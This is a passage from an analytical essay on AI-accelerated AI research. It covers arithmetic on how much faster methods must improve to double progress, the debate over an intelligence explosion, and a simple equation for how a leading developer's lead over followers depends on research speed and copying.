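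A model's ratings of its own role may be unreliable, and the share of work it does is a poor measure of that work's importance. Choosing what to investigate may matter more than carrying out the experiments. Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step. On 129 occasions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. On 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, Claude models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time.

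### Could the process run away?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment. The reasoning is easier to follow with round numbers. Suppose compute and better methods normally contribute equally to progress. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

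0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

New methods depend on experiments as well as people's work. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows as usual, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times (3²) as much work from the same staff. Cotra estimates around ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally put it at 12.

Doubling the speed of progress again would be harder. By the same arithmetic, for progress to be four times as fast as before, methods would have to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the original amount of work. AI might do that work if developers had enough compute to run it.

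*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a general condition for progress to speed up by itself. With the same research effort, 1% more accumulated knowledge must lead to more than 1% more new discoveries. If it leads to less, progress slows unless effort keeps growing. Past estimates for software and AI methods are too low to meet this condition, but they leave out the extra help from AI doing the research.

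Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concluded in September that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion: AI can automate only short pieces of research, further gains need exponentially more money and compute, and progress had not yet accelerated. METR's report, published less than six weeks after Naam's article, weakens the last reason but does not refute the others, since progress can double in speed and then settle at the new rate. Smith also cites an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that found progress had sped up but each unit of it had cost more.

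The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects much faster change. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models already do well, because both reward persistence, combine known ideas and produce results that can be checked. A developer needs a training method to work but doesn't need a theory of why it works. His argument is plausible for small experiments, but some methods show their full value only in large training runs, which are slow and expensive to repeat.

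### A model of the gap

The lead depends on how much faster the leader works than the follower, and how quickly the follower copies. A simple equation can combine them:

change in G per year = (v_L − v_F) − c × G

G is the gap in research-years, where one research-year is the progress a developer would have made in a year before AI helped. The leader's speed is v_L, the follower's own speed is v_F, and c is the rate of copying. A bigger gap leaves more to copy, so the gap stops growing when copying cancels the difference in speed:

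G = (v_L − v_F) / c

The numbers below are invented. The last column is the gap divided by the follower's speed, which is how long the follower would need to do the same work without copying.

| Case | v_L | v_F | c | Gap in research-years | Follower's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast copying | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 months |
| Slow copying | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 16 months |
| Both developers slow by half | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 months |
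| Only the leader slows | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | None |

If a follower is four months behind the leader and both slow by half, the gap in capability also halves, but the follower still needs four months to reach the leader's current level. A general slowdown can therefore make the leader's product stand out less without shortening its lead in time.

If the frontier stops altogether while the follower keeps working, the gap closes in about three and a half months in the first case and about 14 months in the second. This is true whether the leader ran out of ideas or was deliberately pacing itself, unless the follower stops too.

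Automated research could change the outcome by making the leader's speed depend on its lead. Suppose each research-year of advantage gives the leader better private tools that raise its speed by k. The gap then settles at:

G = (v_L − v_F) / (c − k)

Here v_L is the leader's speed before this extra help. With fast copying and k = 0.5, the gap doubles to one research-year, or eight months of the follower's work. If k is as large as c, the gap never levels off, because a bigger lead adds at least as much to the leader's speed as to the follower's copying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes two effects that this equation leaves out: a better model takes time to improve research, and progress gets harder as capability rises. Both would slow the gap's growth.

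We can't infer k from METR's factor of two. Rivals can buy Claude or use their own models, so AI may be speeding up their research as well. The lead widens only from the part of the speed-up that rivals can't get, such as help from an unreleased model or from more compute to run agents.

### What to look for

Present lags cannot settle the question either. A lag of four months, typical of the estimates for open-weight models, fits the fast-copying case, but it would also fit slow copying (c = 0.25) if the leader's speed were only 1.625. Distinguishing the two would require observing how quickly followers catch up after a leader stops improving, and Anthropic's six-week delay is probably too short to measure that.

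It would help more if METR repeated its assessment at OpenAI and at a follower such as Moonshot. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot had all sped up about twofold, automation would be raising the pace for everyone. If Anthropic had sped up twofold and Moonshot hardly at all, Anthropic's lead should start to grow, and the lag on private tests should lengthen over several releases. Comparing unreleased models might show this sooner.

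A self-sustaining process would also show in Anthropic's own results. The pace of progress would have to keep rising while spending on compute grew at its usual rate. If the pace stayed at about twice the old rate, AI would have given research a large boost without making progress self-sustaining.

To test the case for cheap models, researchers should compare leaders and followers on long tasks as well as on tests with a maximum score. If followers matched the leaders on short tasks but fell further behind on the longest ones, customers with difficult work would still have a reason to pay more. If even those customers stopped upgrading, the leaders' extra spending would no longer protect their prices. Sutton's theory predicts that the cost of staying at the frontier will keep rising with revenue and that few companies will remain there. If several new developers reached the frontier on modest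 budgets without copying a leader's outputs, that would be strong evidence against the theory.
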